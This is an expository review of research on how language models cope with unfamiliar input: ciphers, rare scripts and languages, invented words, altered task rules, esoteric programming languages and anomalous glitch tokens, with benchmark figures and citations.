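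One of their test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", which GPT-4 decoded with "own" as the last word. Suppose the letters alone favour "owl" by 95% to 5%, and that "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their" (both figures are invented). The odds of "own" against "owl" are then

1,000 × 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 53 to 1

so the model will almost certainly write "own". If it could read the letters with 99.99% certainty, the odds would be about 1 to 10, and it would usually write "owl". Better decoding therefore reduces the influence of what is likely, but doesn't remove it until the decoding is practically perfect.

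When a sentence contained one unlikely word of this kind, GPT-4 wrote the more likely word more often than the correct one. For example, it changed "otters" to "others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". The same behaviour is useful for fixing typing errors.

On a rare shift, the model can hardly decode the text, so its answer depends almost entirely on the second factor. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered some prompts with well-known quotations, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy, or with a version of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". These answers were fluent but almost unrelated to the code. Correcting an answer would have taken about 68 single-character edits on average, compared with about 3 for a shift of 13.

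Some errors came from the instructions. Given "This decision was influenced by the political climate" encoded with a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded it as a sentence about decryption and a programming language. "Decryption" is a less common word than "decision", so general word frequency can't explain this error. The prompt was about ciphers, which made related words more likely in the answer.

### What changes when the model writes out the steps

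Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, repeated the test but had the models decode one letter at a time. They tested all 25 shifts on seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy, which had been zero on most shifts, rose to an average of 32%. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B followed similar patterns.

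On shift ciphers, GPT-4 was most accurate with the smallest and largest shifts and got worse towards the middle. It seems to count through the alphabet in whichever direction is shorter, so it can undo a shift of 25 by moving one letter forward. If each place it counted carried a 1% risk of error, it would decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time (0.99⁷) with a shift of 1, but only 43% of the time (0.99⁸⁴) with a shift of 12. GPT-4 also mixed up the two directions. With a shift of 20, for example, many of its wrong letters were the ones it would get by moving 20 places the wrong way.

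A shift of 13 should be the hardest of all, but GPT-4's accuracy jumped there. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to memory of the most common cipher. They compared the letters GPT-4 wrote down as steps with its final answers, for 100 common words and 100 nonsense strings at two shifts:

| Out of 100 | Shift 4, common words | Shift 4, nonsense | Shift 13, common words | Shift 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
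| All steps correct | 26 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |
| Right answer after a wrong step | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong answer after correct steps | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |

At a shift of 13, the written steps were entirely correct equally often for words and for nonsense. The 44-point difference in the final answers arose only when the model put the letters together. For instance, if its steps gave "S, T, A, Z", it might write "STAY". This fixes a common word that has a wrong letter in it, but adds an error to a nonsense string that was correct.

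Guessing a likely word can't explain the 19 nonsense strings that GPT-4 got right after a wrong step. At a shift of 4, it did this only once. The model probably had a second, direct way to decode the familiar shift of 13, which could make up for mistakes in the steps.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 the same task with numbers instead of letters. It was nearly perfect, so it could do the arithmetic. When they told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, working step by step no longer helped. The model needed to write the letters out, presumably because it could then base its answer on them. Hahn and Rofin's small transformers benefited from written steps in the same way when they computed parity.

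### Reasoning models and invented ciphers

OpenAI trained its o1 model with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The original team tested an early version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show …* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The model did much better than GPT-4 on rare tasks. It decoded the most likely messages about as well with a shift of 12 as with a shift of 13, but it decoded less likely messages worse with a shift of 12, which is rarer.

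With a shift cipher, o1's accuracy still depended heavily on the likelihood of the message, ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on unlikely messages and on the rare shift, even where its accuracy was the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model may favour likely text while it writes its reasoning, or that it may consider several solutions and choose the one that reads best.

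*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is harder than tests that name the cipher in the prompt, because it gives models only three pairs of plain and encoded text from which to work out the cipher. The benchmark applies nine ciphers to 262 texts that imitate private data, and an answer counts only if every character is correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 45.1% overall, and the reasoning model o1 scored 40.6%.

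| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | shifts letters by 13 | 83% | 60% |
| Atbash | reverses the alphabet, so "a" becomes "z" | 75% | 79% |
| Reverse | writes the text backwards | 64% | 15% |
| SwapPairs | swaps neighbouring characters | 7% | 32% |
| Vigenère | changes the shift from letter to letter, following a keyword | 2% | 7% |
| ParityShift (invented) | changes each letter according to whether its code is odd or even | 58% | 12% |
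| DualAvgCode (invented) | applies several steps to each letter | 5% | 50% |

Claude did far better on ParityShift, which the researchers designed, than on Vigenère, a classic that many websites explain, so these scores don't follow how common the ciphers are. This counts against the conclusion of Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, that language models can decode only methods that occur in their pretraining data. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly decoded 98% of texts encoded with a shift of 3 and 96% of texts in Morse code, but none in Bacon's cipher, which writes each letter as five characters. GPT-4o scored 66%, 81% and zero.

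ParityShift is only a partial refutation. It apparently gives each letter the same replacement every time, and three example texts contain most letters of the alphabet. A model could therefore decode it by looking up letter pairs in the prompt, without discovering the rule. That would still be in-context learning of a new code, but an easy kind. The o1 score on DualAvgCode is also hard to interpret, because the cipher imitates one that OpenAI used to demonstrate o1.

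Li and colleagues repeated the test with the cipher named in the prompt, to separate finding the rule from applying it. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini gained 32 and 14 points, but Claude gained only 5. The two reasoning models had evidently often failed because they did not identify the cipher, whereas most of Claude's remaining failures came from mistakes in working out the key or carrying out the procedure.

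They also noticed that models often replaced words with synonyms, which no letter-by-letter procedure would do. The models must have decoded part of the text and guessed the rest. So the researchers made guessing harder by adding noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Claude's score fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's from 24% to 6%. More than half of Claude's success on these texts therefore depended on their predictability.

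All these models came out in January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can decode. The differences in scores between likely and unlikely messages are more informative, because they appeared in every model the researchers tested for them, from GPT-3.5 to o1.

### Memorized fragments, a partial procedure or correction towards likely text

Each of these explanations accounts for results that the others can't. Memorized strings and tables explain why GPT-4 could undo shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2, and how it recovered nonsense at a shift of 13 after making mistakes in the steps. A procedure that the model carries out unreliably explains why accuracy falls gradually as the number of places to count grows, and why the wrong letters so often correspond to counting in the wrong direction.

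Correction towards likely text explains the famous quotations, the synonyms and the gap between common words and nonsense. It cannot decode text on its own, because a preference for likely sentences contains no information about the code. Memory or a procedure must first narrow the candidates before correction can select among them.

How much a model relies on guessing likely text or on a decoding procedure depends on the test. When GPT-4 had to decode a shift cipher with a rare shift without writing out steps, it produced little more than likely text. When it wrote out the steps, it followed a partial procedure and then corrected the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Base64 scores on random strings are the best evidence for a procedure that works on new text without written steps, because random strings can't be guessed from context. That procedure could still consist of small memorized tables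 that the model applies in the right order.

A test score on ordinary sentences combines all three, so it will overstate how well a model has learned an encoding. Random or deliberately odd messages are a better measure, but errors in them are the hardest to spot, because a sentence the model has wrongly corrected reads better than the true one.

### Rare scripts and languages with few texts

A script that is rare in the training data poses a similar problem to a cipher. Tokenizers often have no single token for a character in such a script, so they represent it as bytes. The Arabic letter "ث", for example, may take two tokens, neither of which means anything alone. To write the script, a network has to learn which bytes can follow each other.

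A model can learn features for a script that makes up only a small share of its training text. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens of the one-layer transformer with the Base64 feature, but the network had several features for it. One responded to the first token of a character split into several tokens, and another responded to the last. A Hebrew feature raised the probability of the byte that begins most Hebrew characters. For a base model of today's size, 0.13% of the training text would be billions of tokens, so even a script with a small share can have plenty of examples.

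A familiar language in an unfamiliar script is only a substitution cipher. An unfamiliar language is harder, because no rule turns its words into English. The model has to get the vocabulary and grammar from its training data or, if they are not there, from the prompt.

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, has almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave language models a Kalamang grammar several hundred pages long, a word list and a small collection of translated sentences. They scored the models' translations with chrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shares with a reference translation.

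| | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| A person who studied the same material | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read an entire Kalamang grammar at once, translated into the language about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The model appeared to have learned the language from a description of its rules.

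Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) disputed that in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*. They separated the book's many translated example sentences from its explanations and tested each part. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on the sentence pairs did about as well as a language model given the book. Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

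The result shows that the models made little use of the explanations, but they may still have learned grammar from the example sentences. The chrF score may also understate the benefit of the explanations, because a wrong ending changes only a few characters, whereas a missing word changes many. Neither study tested models that write out long reasoning, as later ones do. Those models could gain more from a grammar's explanations, since naming the rule in the cipher tests helped reasoning models much more than it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

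Later models may also have seen Kalamang in training, since the grammar book is freely available online and the benchmark has drawn attention to the language since 2023. An experimenter can check by leaving the book out of the prompt. A model that still translates well must have learned some Kalamang in training.

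## Tests with invented words, altered rules and obscure programming languages

Decoding a cipher recovers an ordinary message, but researchers can also make the content itself unfamiliar while keeping the ordinary alphabet. They can invent words, change the rules of a known task or ask for programs in a language that hardly anyone uses.

### Passages made of invented words

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most nouns, verbs and adjectives in English passages with random pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, the function words (such as "the", "over" and "if"), and endings such as -ed and -ing. They then asked post-trained models to translate the result into English.

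One passage begins "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". The remaining English gives away a good deal:

1. Few nouns fit between "has" and "over". "Phlol" is probably something like power, control or priority.
2. The ending 's shows that a strith is a thing that can have a phlaint, and "any" suggests that there are several striths.
3. "Phlaint" appears on both sides, so the clause compares two versions of the same thing, one "sprarb" and one belonging to a strith.
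4. "In the" followed by two capitalized words suggests a place, perhaps a country.

The original clause, about the United States, is "federal law has priority over any particular state's law". With the invented words, the clause alone could also be about a company's policy having priority over a team's, but the next sentence describes what happens to each "phlaint" if the two "lyss" with each other, which fits conflicting laws.

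Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the passage almost perfectly, except that an example about labels on hearing aids became one about cigarettes. Gemini 3 Pro did nearly as well when the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", which also hides any repetition of those words. The passage comes from a 2020 paper, so the models may have seen it in training. However, no model recovered the hearing aid example, which suggests that they rebuilt the text from its structure instead of recalling it.

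A sports article tested on the day of its publication can't have been in the training data. Given a nonsense-word version of one, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player had "88 receptions for 884 yards", helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in place. But it named the wrong teams and turned years of "relative mediocrity" into "steady growth". OpenAI's o3 translated a nonsense-word version of a new Reddit post about whether a Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw as a post about the flavour enhancer MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 translated it as a question about Dutch smoked beef.

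These errors follow from the same rule as those in the cipher tests, where a model weighs how well a message fits the code against how likely the message is. Only one message fits a cipher, but many English texts fit a nonsense passage, so the model chooses the most likely one even if it interprets every clue correctly.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas chose most of their examples as illustrations. They also measured how similar the translations of 150 other passages were to the originals by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning. An embedding captures the topic well, so a translation can score highly even if it gets facts wrong. The examples show that a model can recover the topic and structure of a text that nobody has written before, but not how often it gets the details right.

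### Invented words without a sentence around them

Models do much worse without context. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested models with *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written in English grammar with an invented vocabulary. The models could not define words such as "curple" when asked. After ten minutes of play, a model had worked out that a "dape" is a valid command, since the game answers failed commands with "That's not a dape I recognise". Many of its other definitions were vague.

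People get some meaning from the form of a word alone. English words that begin with "gl", such as "glitter" and "glow", often have to do with shining, and such patterns influence how people judge invented words. According to *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), large language models show little sensitivity to these patterns, but fastText, a much simpler model that represents words using groups of letters, reliably predicts people's judgments. Tokenization may be one reason, because a tokenizer can split an invented word in places that hide its familiar parts.

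The models' success with whole passages therefore seems to come mostly from the grammar around the words. Consistent with this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found in their work on hierarchical grammars that a model uses largely the same neurons for grammar in nonsense sentences as in ordinary ones.

Invented words, too, can appear in training data. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) checked whether 1,339 nonsense words and their plurals occurred in the training data of GPT-2, a base model. All the singular forms did, because part of the data listed every possible three-letter sequence. The plurals of 57% of the words also occurred. Longer strings such as "thwuiffed" are less likely to appear, and a model couldn't learn from a list of letter sequences what a word means in a particular passage.

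### Familiar tasks under altered rules

A model may do well on a task because it has learned a general procedure or just the usual version of the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) distinguished between these explanations by changing one convention of the task and keeping the procedure the same.

Addition in base 9 is a good example. It works like ordinary addition, except that the digits stop at 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62:

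1. Add the right-hand digits: 7 + 2 is nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand digits and the carry: 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100. A model that slips back into base 10 will answer 89.

The table shows how often GPT-4 was right when the prompt stated the rule and told it to think step by step.

| Task | Usual rule | Altered rule | Usual | Altered |
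|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base 10 | base 9 | 98% | 39% |
| Predict a program's output | lists start at position 0 | lists start at position 1 | 74% | 25% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (guessing gives 50%) | standard setup | knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | standard rule | rule for numbers inverted | 100% | 61% |
| Place objects on a map | north is up | map turned by 180 degrees | 98% | 9% |
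| Judge a logical argument | sensible premises | premises that defy common sense | 99% | 83% |

GPT-4 usually passed a separate comprehension check on the altered rule. For example, it gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. But some altered tasks may be harder than the originals, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always match the difficulty.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the drop. When GPT-4 answered without writing out steps, it scored 82% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 23% in base 9 and 38% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are rarer, but they are closer to base 10 and no harder in principle. As with the shift ciphers, the model did better on the common variants.

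GPT-4 had also learned more of the general procedure than its first score suggests. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%. It still made far more mistakes than in base 10, where it was almost perfect.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved letter-string analogies about as well as people do. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", so the solver should change "i j k l" to "i j k m". Two pairs of critics, Hodel and West, and Lewis and Mitchell, then tested models on puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. The models did worse, and both pairs concluded that the models relied on similarity to their training data.

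Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet begins "x y l k w b f z t n". If "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "b f z t" should change to "b f z n". The analogy is the same as before, but the solver has to look up which letter comes next.

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attribute the models' errors to this lookup. Language models are bad at counting positions in a list, so Webb and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used the code only to find the positions of letters, and it did about as well as the human participants, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Of the remaining errors made by the version with code, 46% followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study.

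However, the two versions differed in more than the use of code. Webb and colleagues told the plain GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas the version with code could reason in writing first, which may explain part of the improvement. They also graded the answers from the version with code by hand, and tested it on 120 problems compared with 600 for the plain version.

Either way, GPT-4 could find the analogy once it had a reliable way to track positions, so the critics' results don't show that it lacked the general rule. But the critics are right that a good score on the ordinary alphabet doesn't show that a model can handle an arbitrary order, because the model has seen "l m" many times and can continue the sequence from memory.

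These tests of altered rules and alphabets used models from 2023 and early 2024. The scores are a poor guide to the models of 2025 and 2026, many of which reason at length before answering and can run code. Tests with obscure programming languages are more recent.

### Eighty easy problems in five strange languages

In March 2026, Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, introduced 80 programming problems for models to solve in esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. All five languages can express any computation that Python can:

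- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change their values.
- Befunge-98 programs are two-dimensional grids, and the computer can move through them in any of four directions.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, with calculations hidden in the dialogue.

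Brainfuck shows what makes such languages difficult. The program `>[-<+>]<` adds the second memory cell to the first. It moves right, then repeats a loop that subtracts 1 from the second cell and adds 1 to the first until the second cell reaches 0. If the cells start at 2 and 3, they hold 5 and 0 after three rounds. But a Brainfuck program reads typed numbers one character at a time, and a cell can only hold values up to 255. Adding any two numbers a user types takes one line in Python, while the Brainfuck program also has to read digits, carry between cells, handle minus signs and print the result.

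Sharma and Chopra tested five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt contained documentation for the programming language, and a solution counted only if it passed six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, when it could revise each program up to five times after seeing the errors. In the esoteric languages, no model solved a problem above the easiest of four difficulty levels, and every model scored zero in Whitespace.

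Adding three solved examples to the prompt barely helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores they list for each model imply a smaller one, from 26 solved problems to 31 out of 2,000 attempts. Examples helped GPT-4 much more in base 9, where they pointed to a procedure it largely knew, whereas a few short programs don't supply a method for building long ones.

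### Agents that write programs to write programs

In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (June 2026) gave the same problems to coding agents and got different results. Coding agents are models that can edit files, run programs and keep their work between problems. They could test their code as often as they liked and had three attempts at the hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

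The table shows the percentage of the 80 problems that each agent solved. The first row gives the number of public repositories labeled with each language on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Python has 684,596.

| | Brainfuck | Whitespace | Befunge-98 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 2,028 | 125 | 86 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 88 |
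| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 | 89 | 14 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 81 | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 | 31 | 6 | 3 |

The best agents often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it directly, a method called metaprogramming. Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which is to add two integers, after its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It wrote a Python generator that tracked memory cells by name, and the resulting program of 24,500 characters passed. It reused the generator's parts for later problems.

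When Sharma and colleagues forbade metaprogramming, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. These drops somewhat overstate the effect of losing metaprogramming, because the researchers also removed the agents' command line, which has other uses. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked almost as well as those written in Python.

Weaker agents had more trouble carrying out the strategy than thinking of it. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both with and without a written description of the strategy. With a small library of working Python helper code, it solved 64, as many as Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 without help, 8 with the description and 53 with the library. Haiku 4.5 solved at most 7 with either kind of help.

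### Rare languages or hard languages

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores in their first study mainly to the languages' rarity in training data. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain scores close to zero, because models solve olympiad mathematics. But a hard proof in familiar notation is a different challenge from a simple task in a notation designed to be awkward. They themselves describe the languages' deliberately exotic syntax as more important than the shortage of training data.

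They also cite the types of error as evidence. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, which they group as the rarest languages, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs were not valid code. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid but many did the wrong thing. By their own counts, however, Befunge-98 is rarer than Whitespace, and the design of the languages explains the pattern at least as well as rarity does. Brainfuck treats every character except its eight commands as a comment, so nearly any text with matching brackets is a valid program, whereas Shakespeare has strict rules about who is on stage.

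The agents' scores are stronger evidence against rarity as the main cause. Brainfuck was the hardest of the four languages, or tied for hardest, for five of the six agents, though it should have been the easiest if rarity decided the outcome. GPT-5.4's score in Whitespace rose from 0% in one study to 100% in the other, although the language was just as rare in both. The helper library that raised Sonnet 4.6's score provided tools for managing memory cells and arithmetic, not a large collection of Brainfuck programs.

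Models still do worse in rare languages, which is easier to see in a language that is new but not hard. Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that lists start at position 1. On 53 problems where this difference matters, GPT-4 solved 83% in Python and still solved 41% in ThonPy. Some of this large drop probably comes from patterns learned from Python that a completely unfamiliar language would not trigger.

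The awkward design of the esoteric languages therefore seems to explain most of the gap between them and Python, at least for models that have to write the code directly. Sharma and Chopra note that a causal test would need equally complex artificial languages that appear in the training data in different amounts.

None of the four languages was completely new to the agents, and they had a reference card for each, so Sharma and colleagues don't claim that the prompts lay outside the training distribution. Their results show that an agent can work around its weakness in one language by doing most of the task in another that it handles well.

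### What follows for base models

Nearly all the models in these tests are post-trained. A base model might do badly on the same prompts for a reason unrelated to generalization. After a passage about sprarb phlaints and a request to translate it, the likeliest next text may be more nonsense, just as base models continued oddly tokenized text with misspellings. Wu and colleagues left out open models because those models followed instructions too poorly for anyone to extract an answer.

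A fairer test would put several worked examples before the question, as Levine and colleagues did when they tested old-text models on Python. One could also compare the probabilities a base model assigns to the correct translation and to a fluent wrong one. Either method could show whether the ability to read nonsense comes from pretraining. It probably does, since reading nonsense depends on grammar and on knowing how texts usually go.

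The agents' success is much harder to trace to pretraining. Developers train coding models to run programs, read error messages and try again, and that training may have taught the agents to build and test their own tools. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how a base model would continue a Brainfuck program. The best available comparison is the first study, in which post-trained models had to write the code themselves and almost always failed.

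## Case reports of anomalous tokens and unusual tokenizations

A tokenizer splits an invented word such as "phlaint" into several familiar tokens because its vocabulary has no entry for the whole word. Some equally odd strings do have their own token, even though that token hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. A single anomalous token of this kind, also called a glitch token, can disrupt the model's answer to an otherwise ordinary prompt.

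### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

A network reads each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, base models with the same tokenizer, into clusters. The same strange strings kept appearing among the tokens nearest to the cluster centres, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " guiActiveUn". The leading space is part of each token.

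These tokens kept turning up because they lie near the centre of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, the average token is at a distance of 1.00 from the centre, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" is at 0.06 (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*). Two ordinary tokens in unrelated directions are about √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 apart, but each is only about 1.00 from a token near the centre, so the tokens near the centre are close neighbours of almost every other token.

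Rumbelow and Watkins then asked post-trained models to repeat the strings. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 responded more erratically, saying it couldn't hear, spelling out a different word, or answering "You're a jerk." It also gave different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, which should always produce the same answer. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that several tokens had nearly equal probabilities, so rounding errors changed which one ranked first.

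Rumbelow and Watkins classed 133 of the 50,257 tokens as truly weird. Another 241 merely confused the model, such as "ignty", which it repeated as "sovereignty". The insults are the most famous results, but they are not typical. Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15% of many thousands of answers from the older model contained " newcom", an ordinary token that is part of "newcomer". By mid-February 2023, ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour.

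### What base models do with the same tokens

Base models also failed when Rumbelow and Watkins asked them to repeat the strings, but base models often don't follow requests. A fairer test used a prompt with three examples of a string followed by a copy of itself, then the string to repeat.

| Base model | Anomalous tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated | Nonsense strings repeated | Distance of anomalous tokens from the centre | Average distance |
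|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% | about 1.5 | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% | about 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% | about 0.06 | 1.0 |

GPT-J copied every nonsense string, so the odd appearance of the anomalous strings did not cause the problem. The base models' evasions were blander than those of the instruction-tuned GPT-3 and were mostly repetitive apologies.

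The substitute words seem to come from pretraining. According to *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), the base model code-davinci-002 often answered "distribute" or "disperse" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The post-trained model text-davinci-002 reliably answered "disperse", while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, also post-trained, answered "distribute". The post *anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of instruct* uses such correlations to infer which base model each post-trained model came from. Post-training apparently made one of the base model's substitutes the usual answer and added the conversational reply around it.

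### How a token gets an entry but no training

The usual explanation has five steps:

1. Developers build the tokenizer on a sample of text. If a string is very frequent there, it gets its own token. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the name of a Reddit user who posted in a forum where people count upwards, one number per comment.
2. They train the model on a different selection of text, in which the string is rare or absent.
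3. The token's input embedding gets a training signal only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise it stays near its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training procedure includes weight decay, which makes weights slightly smaller at every step.
4. The token's output vector, g(token), does change. Whenever some other token is the correct one, training adds −η × Q(token | prompt) × f(prompt) to it, where η is the step size. For a token that is never correct, all these changes lower its score, so the model learns never to write it.
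5. When a user types the string, the first layer receives an embedding that training never fitted it to handle, and every later layer works with the result.

Repeating a token requires both reading and writing it, which is why the repetition test detects these tokens so well.

GPT-2 complicates step 3 because it uses the same vector for each token's input and output, so the changes in step 4 also move the input embedding. This could explain why the anomalous tokens in GPT-2 XL lie unusually far from the centre, but in GPT-2 small, which also shares its vectors, they lie unusually close to it. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that the models may have started from different random values.

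The best evidence for the explanation comes from models that share a tokenizer but not a training corpus. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) used each model's embeddings to shortlist the 2% of tokens that looked least trained. They gave the model prompts designed to make it repeat each shortlisted token, and counted the token as confirmed as undertrained if its probability stayed below 1%. All the models in this table are base models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

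| Model | Tokenizer | Training text compared with the tokenizer's | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | similar | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | different | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | different | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | same corpus (the Pile) | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | same corpus (the Pile) | 14 |
| OLMo 7B | GPT-NeoX | different | 178 |

Both tokenizers had more confirmed tokens when the model was trained on different text from the tokenizer. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2.

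OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also count how often each token occurred. Their measures of the embeddings tracked these counts closely, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can count tokens this way for GPT-3, so the claim that its anomalous tokens were new to the model rests on comparison with open models. No count is needed for the tokens that many vocabularies contain for the bytes F5 to FF, because valid text in UTF-8, the standard encoding, never uses those bytes.

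### Tokens that a mismatch between corpora does not explain

GPT-NeoX still had ten confirmed untrained tokens, although its tokenizer was built from the same corpus the model was trained on. At least some of them, such as "FFIRMED", look like pieces of longer words. A tokenizer keeps every intermediate token it creates while merging. To build " TheNitromeFan", for example, it first built " TheNitrome". Text containing the full name always produces the longer token, so the shorter one may never appear in training, however often the name occurs. The shorter token can therefore go untrained, as the explanation requires, even when the tokenizer and the model share a corpus.

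Other anomalous tokens have clearly had some training. One, the name of someone who posted in the counting forum, is misread as "182", which fits the forum's subject. *anomalous tokens in deepseek v3 and r1*, a post linked by Willison (2025), describes a more informative example. DeepSeek-V3 often reads "kasarangang", a Cebuano word for "moderate", as "temperature" or "°C". The post attributes this to Cebuano Wikipedia, which often uses the word in descriptions of temperature. The model had evidently learned the contexts in which the word appears but not its meaning. Tokens such as "referentziak", by contrast, act like blanks.

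That investigation tested 70,698 tokens from DeepSeek's vocabulary twice each, after filtering out most of the Chinese ones. It used the company's chat service, so its results concern post-trained models. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, has the same anomalous tokens but reacts to them differently. When given one of the English ones alone, it often answered a very specific mathematics question that wasn't in the prompt. This is plausibly because its reinforcement learning included many mathematics problems, so it treats a prompt it can't interpret as another one.

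Lack of training can't explain every odd reaction to a token. The marker that ends R1's written reasoning disrupts R1 when it appears in a prompt, but V3 treats it as a normal token. R1 must have seen this marker often in training, since it closes every chain of thought. The marker probably disrupts R1 because R1 has learned its function and acts on it even where the marker doesn't belong.

A model may also be unable to output a token that it can read as input. AI21's Jamba model has a marker for the start of a text. The embeddings show that the marker occurred in training, yet the model never gives it a probability above about 10⁻⁸. The marker always comes first in a text, so it was never the correct next token. A token that fails the repetition test is therefore not necessarily untrained.

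### Counts that differ by a factor of forty

The share of tokens counted as anomalous depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo's strict test typically confirms between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary as anomalous. In *AnomaLLMy*, Waligóra (2024) had access only to GPT-4's answers and looked for low-confidence predictions, finding 413 major and 65 minor anomalies among about 100,000 tokens.

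Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a much broader definition. They asked seven post-trained models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, applied the same three tasks to ten recent models and found that each failed on 12% to 20% of its vocabulary. They counted 22,026 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

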